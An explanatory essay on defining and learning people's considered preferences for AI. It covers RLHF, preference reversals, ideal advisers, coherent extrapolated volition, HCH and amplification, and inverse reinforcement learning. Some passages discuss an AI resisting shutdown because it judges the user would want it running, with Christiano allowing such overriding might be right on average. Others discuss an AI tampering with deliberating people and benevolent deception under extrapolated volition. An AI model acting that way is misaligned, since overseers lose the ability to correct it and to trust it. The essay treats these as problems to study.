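# Learning what people would want on reflection, and using it in AI-assisted deliberation

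## Momentary, long-term and considered preferences

A considered preference, or preference on reflection, is what a person would want after adequate thought, information and argument. It can differ from what the person clicks on, buys, rates highly or says when asked. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long argued about this difference, and it became a practical problem when companies began building software that learns from people's choices. Recommender systems, which pick the next song or video, infer what users like mainly from what they have played or clicked. Developers of language models collect quick judgments about which of two answers is better and train their models to produce more answers like the preferred ones. If quick judgments are poor evidence of what people would want on reflection, such systems will learn the wrong thing, and better learning methods alone will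 not help.

### Preference, utility and learning from comparisons

The word "preference" has several uses. Economists usually infer preferences from choices, so someone who chooses tea over coffee has revealed a preference for tea. Philosophers and survey researchers more often ask people directly. Psychologists distinguish a desire, which is for one object and has some intensity, from a preference, which compares alternatives. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, review these uses and propose a very broad definition that covers any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. Most methods for learning preferences use the narrower, comparative sense, in which preferring A to B means ranking A above B. A momentary preference is what a person chooses or says at once, without much thought.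 An elicited preference is what a person reports when asked, and it may be hasty or careful.

Utility is a number that represents how much someone values an option, with preferred options getting higher numbers. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) sets out two conditions that a person's preferences must meet for such numbers to exist for a finite list of options. The preferences must be complete, meaning that given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, so someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Theories of rational choice add a principle of invariance, which says that the ranking should not depend on how the options are described or how the question is asked.

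A preference model is a program that predicts how a particular person or group would rank or rate options. Developers call it a reward model when they use its output to train another AI system. (Some authors use the term "preference model" differently, for the rule by which a person's underlying values are supposed to turn into choices.)

The main use of reward models is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model produces two answers to the same request, and a person, often a paid annotator, marks the better one. After many such comparisons the developers fit a reward model that assigns every answer a score. They then train the language model to give answers that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

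P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability that a person chooses one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If they differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

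Suppose annotators compare A with B a hundred times and pick A 75 times. The odds are 3 to 1, so the fitted gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Suppose B then beats C in 60 comparisons out of a hundred, for a gap of about 0.41. The gaps add up to 1.50, and the formula predicts that A will beat C about 82% of the time, though nobody has compared the two. The method therefore needs fewer comparisons, but it assumes that every answer has a place on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. The fitted gap between A and B is also the same whether the votes come from a hundred people who all waver or from 75 who firmly want A and 25 who firmly want B. The formula has no term for how long anyone thought before choosing.

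### How far ahead, and how much thought

A preference's time horizon is separate from how much thought went into it. A person can have a hasty preference about the distant future, or think hard about what to do in the next ten minutes. "Short-term" and "long-term" are therefore misleading names for hasty and considered preferences.

A 2019 dispute shows how easily even specialists confuse the two. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had argued in earlier posts for AI systems that serve their users' "short-term preferences". Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considered whether people with such systems could compete with an AI whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that whatever strategy that AI might use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one. In the comments, Wei Dai doubted that this assumption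 was compatible with serving short-term preferences. He argued that an assistant that respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, and will lose to a system that plans far ahead. Christiano replied that he meant something closer to wanting to make money and stay in control of the company that makes it than to wanting to start a car company because one hears that car companies are profitable. Dai found this suspicious because the preferences looked narrow whenever Christiano argued that the design was safe, and broad whenever he argued that it could compete.

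Christiano replied that he had meant "short-term preferences-on-reflection" all along, and that the distinction that most needed clarifying was between preferences as elicited and preferences on reflection. He gave a good reason for wanting preferences on reflection. Users of a powerful AI system may be unable to tell whether they are still in control of their situation. If so, their preference for staying in control cannot simply be a preference for situations in which they would say, if asked, that they are in control.

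Issa Rice, still confused, listed six things that "short" and "long" might mean:

- how far into the future the preference reaches;
- whether the AI system goes by an estimate of how good the next action is, or freely optimizes the future towards a goal;
- how much reflection the person has undergone;
- how far the system's search for good actions extends;
- whether one reads the preference *de dicto* or *de re* (roughly, by its wording or by the thing it refers to);
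- whether a person can understand the reasons for an action, or can only run a procedure that evaluates them.

Christiano replied that by "short" he meant a near horizon and a focus on the next action, and by "on reflection" he meant a lot of thought. The other items on the list were separate matters. He also conceded that he had used "narrow" in an older post for what he now called "short-term". Dai later included the difference between "narrow" and "short-term" in his *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (IDA, iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's scheme for training capable AI systems).

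Abram Demski asked whether a system that serves people's short-term preferences on reflection would give them candy. On reflection, people do like the taste of candy and junk food, and they refrain only because of longer-term concerns, which such a system might ignore. Christiano said it would not ignore them, because his preferences about the near future rank near-term outcomes partly by what those outcomes lead to later. A short-term preference is about the near future, but the reasons for it can include effects at any later time.

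An invented person, Ana, can fill all four combinations.

| | At once, with little thought | After adequate thought, information and argument |
|---|---|---|
| **About the near future** | Ana sees candy at the checkout and wants it this evening. | Ana thinks about her sleep and her next blood test, and wants fruit this evening. |
| **About the distant future** | A friend asks how long she hopes to live, and Ana says "to a hundred". | Ana reads about very old age, talks with people who have reached it, and would rather have fewer years in good health. |

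Both entries in the bottom row are long-term preferences, but the one on the left is as hasty as the wish for candy. A system that does Ana's shopping tonight needs to get the fruit right but does not need a plan for her nineties.

Rice and Dai both stressed that a system serving considered preferences may well leave its user unhappy, because people on reflection will disagree with their present selves about many things. Dai gave the example of a shutdown button. If the system concludes, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, it will resist when the user tries to switch it off. Christiano thought that a well-calibrated system that overrode its user's wish for control would be right on average, but he allowed that designers might want to guarantee that control anyway, for robustness. Allowing for that seems wise, because the system would be right on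 average only if it already estimated considered preferences well, and Dai pointed out that a system could learn what a user wants now and still learn the wrong way to reflect on it.

What people would say on reflection may also be the wrong target. Christiano used "actual preferences" to mean whatever an AI would have to satisfy for him to prefer it to any other kind of AI. He did not claim that these are the same as what he would say after some idealized process of reflection. His reflective self might be selfish, with values opposed to his present ones. Any particular process might go wrong, and possibly none gets the answer right. He still held that such a process is the best mechanism available, because any other way of finding out a person's actual preferences can become a step in it. If he is right, no other method beats the best process of reflection, but that process might still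 be a bad guide, and nobody has yet said which process is best.

### Preferences that people form when asked

All of this assumes that people already have preferences that reflection can uncover. Psychologists have good evidence that on unfamiliar questions, people's preferences are often less fully formed than one would think.

The classic demonstration comes from Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who ran it at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. The safer bet offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The riskier bet offered 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both bets paid 9 chips on average, with each chip worth 25 cents. When players chose between the bets, they split about evenly. When the same players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the riskier bet higher about 88% of the time. Of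 the players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

Economists did not like this. Slovic recounts how David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed a study to eliminate the reversals, which nevertheless persisted. Later work by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found that only 10% of the reversals came from intransitive preferences. The other 90% were failures of invariance, meaning that people ranked the bets differently when choosing than when pricing, most often because they overpriced the long shot. They probably did so because a question about money draws attention to the amounts of money on offer. When the researchers replaced cash prizes with things like a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

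Similar reversals occur outside casinos. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74% took the earlier payment. When the same people stated the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each payment, 75% put the higher value on the later one. Whether they appeared patient depended on the question. In a problem about road safety, 67% of respondents chose the program that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen that program.

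Slovic concludes that when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, people put together a ranking on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than consulting a finished one. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) describes people as working out specific preferences from more basic values, using cues that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. The same three psychologists warned in *Knowing What You Want* (1988) that questioning people who do not know what they want can add random error, hint at a "correct" answer, or make a vague opinion look firm and extreme.

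Annotators who compare chatbot answers are often in this position, and it matters which of these errors they make. Random slips largely cancel out over many comparisons, but the effects of wording and context push many people the same way, so collecting more data does not remove them. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that targeted corruption of comparison data did far more damage than random corruption at the same rate. The work builds on studies of choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly swap a person's answer and the person often fails to notice. The effects of a swap can last. In earlier experiments, people shifted their voting intentions after researchers covertly reversed their stated political attitudes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) accepts a milder reading, that an annotator whose verdicts vary may often be weighing legitimate considerations differently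 in different contexts, in which case the variation is not an error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still counts it as an open question whether paired comparisons capture preferences in their intended form, and whether repeated labeling shifts annotators' preferences.

"Capturing" a preference can therefore mean either discovering one that existed before anyone asked or helping to form one that did not. Hatgis-Kessell and Knox (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, take the first view. They assume that each person has a hidden reward function, and they test training and interface designs meant to bring people's expressed preferences closer to the rule a learning algorithm assumes they follow. Every type of intervention had a significant effect for at least one such rule. They aim to change how people express their values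 without changing the values themselves, but that separation is hard to check if people partly form their values while answering. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, take the second view. They advise people who design surveys on the worth of wetlands or clean air to see themselves as architects, who build a defensible statement of value, rather than as archaeologists.

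The evidence is compatible with both views. Two teams of economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in market experiments that used repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The market may have revealed what the participants had really wanted, or it may equally have trained them to want something consistent. The constructive view applies best to hard and unfamiliar questions, and even there people's more basic values limit what they can sincerely arrive at. But on such questions, two careful procedures might lead the same person to different considered preferences, with nothing further to show that either is mistaken. Slovic accepts this for patients choosing a treatment, saying that quite different justifications could be equally legitimate, provided the patient has thought them through.

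Anyone who wants AI systems to serve considered preferences therefore needs to define them first, because the definition determines what counts as evidence. The next step is to collect data, from behavior, quick answers or slow ones, and build a model that predicts from them what people would conclude on reflection. Deliberation, with an AI system or among citizens, can then change the preferences that the model was supposed to predict. Finally, a group has to turn its members' preferences into one decision.

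## Defining what a person would conclude on reflection

No one has all the relevant information or unlimited time to think. Definitions of a considered preference therefore usually describe an idealized reflection, in which the person is imagined thinking under better conditions than the real ones, and take its outcome as what the person would want. Philosophers developed the idea to explain what makes something good for someone. AI researchers adopted it because they needed a goal they could state precisely enough for a machine to pursue.

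### Ideal advisers

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt idealized only a person's information. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments. This must happen without praise, blame or any talk of what is worth wanting. A student who hopes to become a surgeon mainly because her father admired surgeons may lose that wish once she has pictured the working week often enough, which would make it irrational in Brandt's sense.

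In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton added a second step. He first imagines A+, an improved version of an actual person A, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

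Railton needs this extra step because idealizing people changes what they need. A+ doesn't want more information, because he already has all of it, but he may well want A to look for some. Michael Smith, who defended a similar account of reasons for action in the 1990s, used the example of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. A fully rational version of the player would be calm and would walk over to shake the winner's hand. The actual player is so angry that he would hit the winner with his racket if he got that close, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court. Besides being fully informed, Smith's fully rational person works her desires into a coherent and unified set. Smith expected that fully rational people would end up agreeing about what to do in any given circumstances, which Railton's account does not require.

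Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he cannot tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, even though he knows how little Lonnie would enjoy them.

On Railton's view, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make the fluids good for him. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus recommends the fluids, but the recommendation does not make them good for him. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to an ideally informed person who puts the chance of a certain rate of radioactive decay at one in five. The chance is one in five because of the physics, not because of her confidence. If Railton is right, a doctor can know what is good for Lonnie without imagining Lonnie-Plus,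 and a preference model can be accurate without simulating anyone's reflection.

Zhuang (2025) objects that the account fails for things that are good in themselves rather than as a means to something else. Lonnie has a reason to listen to advice about dehydration because he already wants to feel better. But suppose Lonnie-Plus wanted him to take up the cello for its own sake, and nothing Lonnie now cares about gave him a reason to do so. Zhuang argues that for such goods the account either has no normative force, so Lonnie may ignore the advice, or is circular. This is a serious problem for a theory of goodness, but a smaller one for AI designers, who can aim at what users would want on reflection without claiming to have explained value.

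Railton himself raises a more practical worry, that giving a person the knowledge and abilities of A+ may alter the interests the exercise was supposed to measure. He notes that ordinary surveys have the same problem, since merely reflecting on one's preferences can affect them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Ideal-adviser theories concern one person at a time, and nobody intended them to be put into practice. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a similar idealization of all humanity as the goal of a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

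Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's "volition", because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The Fred who knows this differs very little from the actual Fred. The difference is much larger if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the question is what the code of a safe AI should look like. He would need years of education before he could answer. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would even recognize the educated one, and he expects that Freds with slightly different histories would write different AIs.

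The proposal is that the AI should work out what humanity would want under four improvements.

- **If people knew more.** This covers plain errors of fact, like Fred's about the boxes.
- **If they thought faster.** Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear.
- **If they were more the people they wished they were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.
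- **If they had grown up farther together.** The AI should model people arguing with and influencing one another, not a person who makes every decision alone in a padded cell.

The AI then looks for wishes that these improved people agree on. A majority is not enough, since a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

Yudkowsky also gives three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when the best possible prediction is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would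 find the result incomprehensible. As any of these increases, the weight given to a command to do something should fall much faster than the weight given to a warning. Suppose humanity's remote descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today can understand. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but perhaps it should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

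Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about agreement and influence did not belong in the core proposal. He now wanted the extrapolation to be only an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what procedure humanity would prefer. The system should replace itself if humanity would prefer a different kind of extrapolation, and shut down if humanity would prefer no such AI at all. If people's wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should fail visibly and safely.

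The paper does not explain how to extrapolate a person's volition. The AI takes in a readout or model of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and outputs his volition. Yudkowsky openly acknowledges this gap and calls his three measures ad hoc. More recent work tends to keep his starting point but drop the expectation of agreement. *Positive Alignment* (2026), for example, treats the proposal as a precursor but does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint.

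### Reflection as a formula

Nick Bostrom calls this strategy indirect normativity. Designers who cannot write down the right values instead describe a process that would find them. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a description mathematically exact. He claimed that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

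The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and specifies a simulated environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. At the end, the brain states a utility function U, and the AI's goal is to maximize U. U has a definite value even if nobody runs the simulation, just as there is a definite number of primes below some huge number even if nobody ever counts them. The AI only has to make good guesses about U.

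In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano writes the goal as maximizing E[U(w)], where U(w) is how good he would judge the world w to be after idealized reflection, and E is the expected value given the AI's uncertainty. Suppose scores run from -1 to 1, and the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that some irreversible project would be judged very good on reflection (a score of 1) and a 40% chance that it would be judged very bad (-1). Starting the project at once has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (-1) = 0.2. Suppose the AI can instead keep people safe until they have made up their minds and then do as they say, which would score 1 whatever they decide, minus 0.1 for the delay. Waiting then scores 0.9. An AI with this goal can thus have good reason to wait and listen even when it knows little about human values, as Christiano hopes.

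*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* mainly objects that engineering a simulated brain involves hidden moral choices. The designers must decide whether the brain should feel hunger, which makes people think badly and give less to others, although knowing what it is like is part of what makes them care about others. They must also choose whose brain to model and how long to run it. A defender can answer that a wrong choice may do little harm if the simulated person can notice the problem and correct for it, as people do when they postpone a decision until after lunch. But this fails if the person can't notice the problem, and someone simulated without compassion might not realize it was missing.

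In a later sketch, Christiano replaces the imaginary humans with real people, whom the AI protects while they deliberate. The AI's score depends on what they eventually conclude, so it could raise its score by tampering with them. Christiano therefore has them judge, for each short period, what fraction of what they value survived in the person they became. The score is the product of these fractions and their final verdict. If 99.99% survives each of a thousand periods, the product of the fractions is still about 90%. If the AI ever replaces someone with an accomplice, the fraction for that period is zero, and no later success can make up for it, as it could if the fractions were added. Christiano says that the method has many problems, and it depends on people being able to detect the tampering.

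### Consulting copies of oneself

A person who thinks for centuries may go mad or become a different person. Christiano's other main proposal gives each person at most a few days to think, and its power comes from people consulting one another.

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagines spending a few days on a question with all the usual tools, such as books, programs and friends, plus an oracle J that instantly answers any further question. Write R[J] for the answers he would produce with J to consult. R[J] should be at least as good as J, because he can always ask J and copy out the reply. Now suppose that the two are the same:

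J = R[J]

Then more reflection of this kind changes nothing, and J is his considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that its answers can be partly random. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) gives this arrangement its usual name, HCH, which is an abbreviation of the paper's title. In the paper, Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

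For example, Ana, the invented person from the previous section, wonders whether, on reflection, she would want to leave the city for the small town where her sister lives. She has a day to answer, and so does every copy she consults.

At the top, Ana divides the question into three: what her working life would be like there, how much living near her sister would change her days, and what she is probably overlooking.

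One level down, the copy given the question about work asks which local firms could use Ana's skills and how others in her trade have fared after a similar move. The copy given the question about her sister asks how often siblings who live near each other actually meet and how Ana's own long visits have gone. The third asks what people who regret moving complain about and which of her past decisions Ana regrets.

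Two levels down, six copies each spend a day on one of these narrow questions. They could ask further questions, but in this example they stop here. One finds two suitable firms, both of which pay a fifth less. Another learns that people in Ana's trade usually keep their old clients for about a year. The copy above them combines the two findings and reports that Ana's income would stay steady for a year and then fall by about a fifth. A third copy reports that people who moved to be near one relative often complain of knowing nobody else, and a fourth reports that Ana's worst decisions came straight after a quarrel. The copy above them warns Ana to spend a winter in the town first. Ana reads the three summaries and concludes that she would want to move if the winter goes well.

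Her one-day answer draws on ten days of thinking. If every copy asked ten questions, two levels would take 111 days of thinking. Ten levels would take about 11 billion days, or some thirty million years, so nobody can run such a tree.

Christiano's iterated amplification scheme approximates the tree with a trained model. It starts with a weak AI model, A[0]. Ana answers many questions with help from copies of A[0], and the developers train a new model, A[1], to give in seconds the answers that took her and her helpers a day. She then answers questions with copies of A[1], and the developers train A[2] on the results. If the training were perfect, each round would add a level to the tree and take only one more set of working days. Training is never perfect, and a flaw in A[1] can affect everything Ana does with its help.

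*Implementing our considered judgment* describes an early scheme of this kind and a flaw in it. A predictor answers 99% of questions alone. The person works on the other 1%, and the predictor learns from the results. If the training questions are random strings of text, nearly all of them will be gibberish, so a predictor could answer 99.999% of them correctly and still be wrong about every question anyone would ask. Christiano proposes having the predictor generate training questions like the ones it predicts it will face.

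It is also uncertain whether many short bouts of thought can replace a long one. Amplification is more like adding people than giving one person more time. The hope is that the benefits are similar, so that an enormous team of copies of a business owner could draft a contract as well as an owner who was already an expert. Christiano raises the case of a four-year-old, whose considered judgment about political economy, on his definition, would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He thinks adults are past some threshold because they know to ask questions like "How should I approach this question?" He may be right, but this is a guess about human minds, and his definition gives no reason to believe it.

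Brouwer's theorem also does not guarantee that there is only one J. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it, pointed out that some solutions might be weird. For example, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer to everything would satisfy J = R[J]. Christiano had considered a similar case and thought it unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions without help and would be unlikely to come up with such an answer on their own. If heavy scrutiny did not catch such answers, he would restrict people to chains of questions that come to an end, as Ana's do. This would rule out answers supported only by themselves, though a persuasive error could still pass up the chain.

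### How the proposals differ

Issa Rice compared nine ways of using deliberation to find out people's actual preferences. Five of them show the main differences. The "uploads" in the table are computer emulations of human brains, and Christiano's 2012 proposal is closest to the uploads row.

| | Does the thinking happen in human brains? | Does it resemble human thought? | Is the result stated outright? | Could people understand the result? |
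|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People thinking for a long time** | Yes | Yes | Yes, hopefully | Yes |
| **Uploads thinking for a long time** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **HCH** | Yes | No | Depends on the question | Not applicable |
| **Amplification by imitation** | No | No | Depends on the question | No |
| **Coherent extrapolated volition** | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

HCH is unusual because every step happens in a human brain, but the whole process does not resemble human thought, since no one in it follows the argument from beginning to end. Whether it states anyone's preferences explicitly depends on what people ask it. If Ana asks only for help booking a train, her considered preferences will be reflected in how the system books it, but nobody will see a list of them.

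Rice also counted speed as a difference. Uploads could do generations of thinking in less calendar time than people would need, and amplification takes human days during training but then answers quickly. Speed matters more if many AI systems are competing, because people will then need at least provisional answers early to know which resources are worth acquiring. A cautious project that is far ahead of the rest can wait. Yudkowsky's proposal falls between these cases, since he described it as emergency first aid that leaves humanity to do its own work afterwards.

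### Can reflection give one answer?

The best-known philosophical objection to ideal advisers is that one adviser may be unable to appreciate all the lives she has to compare. To say which of several lives would be best for Ana, Ana-Plus must know what it is like to live each of them. David Sobel pointed out that living some lives includes being unaware of the others, as it does for a woman who has always lived in a closed religious community. If Ana-Plus tries the lives one after another, she brings memories of the others to this one. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, we can't predict how the shock will affect her judgment. Connie Rosati added that people need particular temperaments to appreciate particular lives. Someone who could enjoy running for office may be unable to enjoy silence as a hermit does. An adviser with both temperaments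 might no longer be Ana, and it is unclear why Ana should defer to her.

This seems right about whole lives, and a tree of copies does not solve the problem. Each copy could study one life, but Ana at the top would receive only reports, and Sobel doubted that reports could convey what a life is like. The best reply is to ask less of the idealized self. Lonnie-Plus does not need to have lived as a hermit to see that Lonnie should drink water. Railton also allowed that A+ might find several alternatives equally appealing, in which case each is best for A. An AI system would still be very useful if it learned Ana's considered preferences about her evenings, savings and medical care but had no opinion on whether she should have been a hermit.

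Even on modest questions, the result may depend on the order in which a person encounters the arguments. Railton hoped to reach A+ through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly clear effect on what the person wants. He admitted that this works only if the order makes no difference, which he called "a big 'if'". The experiments on preference reversals give some reason to doubt that this condition holds, since people ranked the same two bets differently depending on which question they were asked. Ten arguments can come in more than three and a half million orders. A defender can treat disagreement between orders as what Yudkowsky called spread, and act only on conclusions that most orders share, though how many would qualify is unknown. This is sound advice, and unlike most of these proposals, researchers can partly test it by giving similar people the same material in different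 orders.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith argues that the problem is harder still, because choosing among ways to idealize a person requires a standard for good reflection, which the idealization was supposed to supply. He sees the appeal of idealizing to correct errors. If Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a simple robot without consciousness, then surely Alfred is making some kind of mistake. But there are many ways to idealize Alfred beyond correcting such errors. One version of him thinks alone for a thousand years, another argues with friends, and another first enlarges his brain. They may end up with different values, and each may regard his own path as the proper one.

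Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. He wanted people's wishes to be extrapolated in the way they would wish, so that Alfred has a say in how he is idealized. But he also allowed that different reasonable starting definitions might settle into different final ones, each stable by its own standards. Carlsmith concludes that people can still be wrong about facts and means, and can still choose to give some authority to what certain versions of themselves would think. But they can no longer hope that idealization will yield a single standard that binds them whatever they choose. For designers, this means that choosing a process is itself a decision that users might reasonably contest, and that a conclusion reached by several different processes deserves more trust than one reached by a single process.

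All this assumes that reflection tends to make people wiser. Wei Dai doubts that anyone understands why it should. He thinks that a person who deliberates in isolation is very likely to get stuck or "go off the rails", and that groups often do so too. Civilization as a whole has perhaps made progress over the very long run, but in his view the process is fragile, and nobody knows how to reproduce it artificially. Yudkowsky's ban on the padded cell addresses the problem of isolation but not the problem with groups, because a simulated society can talk itself into a disaster just as a real one can. Christiano's turn to real people avoids having to imitate civilization, but it exposes them to the AI's influence while they think.

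Dai's objection is strongest against long extrapolations. People have plenty of everyday evidence that sleeping on a decision about a job, or talking it over with a friend, improves the decision, but they have no such evidence about a thousand years of thought.

### Norms in place of preferences

Some critics want to drop preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against a set of assumptions they call preferentism. On this view, people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, and being rational means maximizing expected utility. So an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences or, if it serves many people, their preferences added together.

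They reply that preferences are not basic. People construct them from reasons and values, using concepts such as kindness or dignity that a bare ranking leaves out. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. Someone torn between pursuing a career and caring for a sick parent need not prefer either option or be indifferent between them. Her preferences are then incomplete, so no utility function can fully represent them. Utility theory also provides no standard for which preferences are acceptable, and no clear guidance for cases where a person's preferences change or differ between settings.

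Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles. A general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does, and a system with a narrower job should meet the standards of that job. The people a system affects should negotiate and agree on its norms. The result would be many AI systems with different standards, rather than one powerful system that maximizes humanity's preferences.

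A defender of considered preferences can accept much of this criticism. Most of it applies to preferences as people reveal them in choices or state them on request, and distrust of those preferences also motivates the proposals in this section. Reflection does not require a complete ranking. When values are incommensurable, reflection will leave some questions unsettled, and a system can leave those to the person. The negotiated norms also raise the question of what people would conclude on reflection. A standard has little authority if the people affected agree on it in haste or ignorance, and requiring one that they would accept after adequate thought and information means relying on their considered judgments about norms.

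The norms of the assistant's role do add something, though. Suppose a man asks for help with a letter meant to wound his former wife, and would still want to send it after the fullest reflection. His considered preference gives the assistant no reason to refuse, but the norms of its role might, because his former wife also has a stake in them. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, makes a similar objection to coherent extrapolated volition: an AI following it would deceive people if it concluded that an idealized humanity would approve of the deception as benevolent. The paper instead proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even extrapolated wishes cannot override, with room for pluralism beyond them. The argument for these standards is that they are preconditions for achieving almost any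 goal, and that people can check today whether a system is accurate and competent but cannot check what an idealized humanity would want.

The two views are easiest to combine if norms set the limits and considered preferences guide the choices within them. For example, no professional standard settles whether Ana should move to her sister's town. A good human assistant would try to work out what Ana would want if she thought it over, starting with her past choices and how they turned out.

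## Inferring lasting preferences from behavior

A program that learns from someone's past choices needs a model of how the person made them. The standard technique, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for rewards that would make the person's behavior sensible. Most versions assume that people choose what best serves their own preferences, apart from random errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that many human errors are systematic. For example, someone may smoke every day, regret it and want to quit. A program that treats errors as random would infer that this person values smoking highly. It might be wrong about what the person wants even if it accurately predicts when they will smoke.

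### A donut and a salad

Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, a well-known account of human impatience. A reward d steps in the future counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how steeply the person discounts. Suppose k is 1 and a step is a day. The person then prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts for $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the first counts for $3.44 and the second for $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, they switch and take the $100. Someone who discounted by a constant percentage per day would never reverse their choice like this.

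Suppose a donut gives Ana, the invented person from the earlier sections, +10 when she eats it and -10 one step later, when she feels sick. A salad gives her +2 at once and +4 one step later. With k = 1, at the door of the food court the donut is worth 10 - 10/2 = 5 to her and the salad is worth 2 + 4/2 = 4. From four steps away, the donut is worth 10/5 - 10/6, or about 0.33, and the salad is worth 2/5 + 4/6, or about 1.07.

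| | Donut | Salad |
|---|---|---|
| At the door | 5 | 4 |
| Four steps away | 0.33 | 1.07 |
| Without discounting | 0 | 6 |

Even one step away the salad is ahead, by 2.33 to 1.67, so Ana changes her mind only at the door.

Suppose a program has a record of a hundred lunches that Ana chose at the door. If her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the discounted values as scores, she takes the donut about 73 times. A program that assumes consistent choice will score the donut about 1 point above the salad and recommend more donuts. A program that allows for discounting can also explain her choices by a salad worth 6 to her and a donut worth nothing.

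It cannot confirm that explanation from these lunches alone, because a person who didn't discount and liked donuts slightly better would choose the same way. Lunches that Ana orders in advance are more informative. The formula predicts that she picks the salad about 68% of the time when she orders four steps ahead. No fixed ranking of the two foods predicts that she would mostly choose donuts at the door but mostly salads in advance, however noisy her choices are.

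### Inferring beliefs and biases along with preferences

Evans and colleagues combine discounting with two other sources of bad choices, one of which is noise. Their simulated person, or agent, takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(α × EU), where EU is the expected discounted utility of the action and everything that follows from it. If α is zero, the agent acts at random, and the larger α is, the more reliably it takes the action with the highest EU. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

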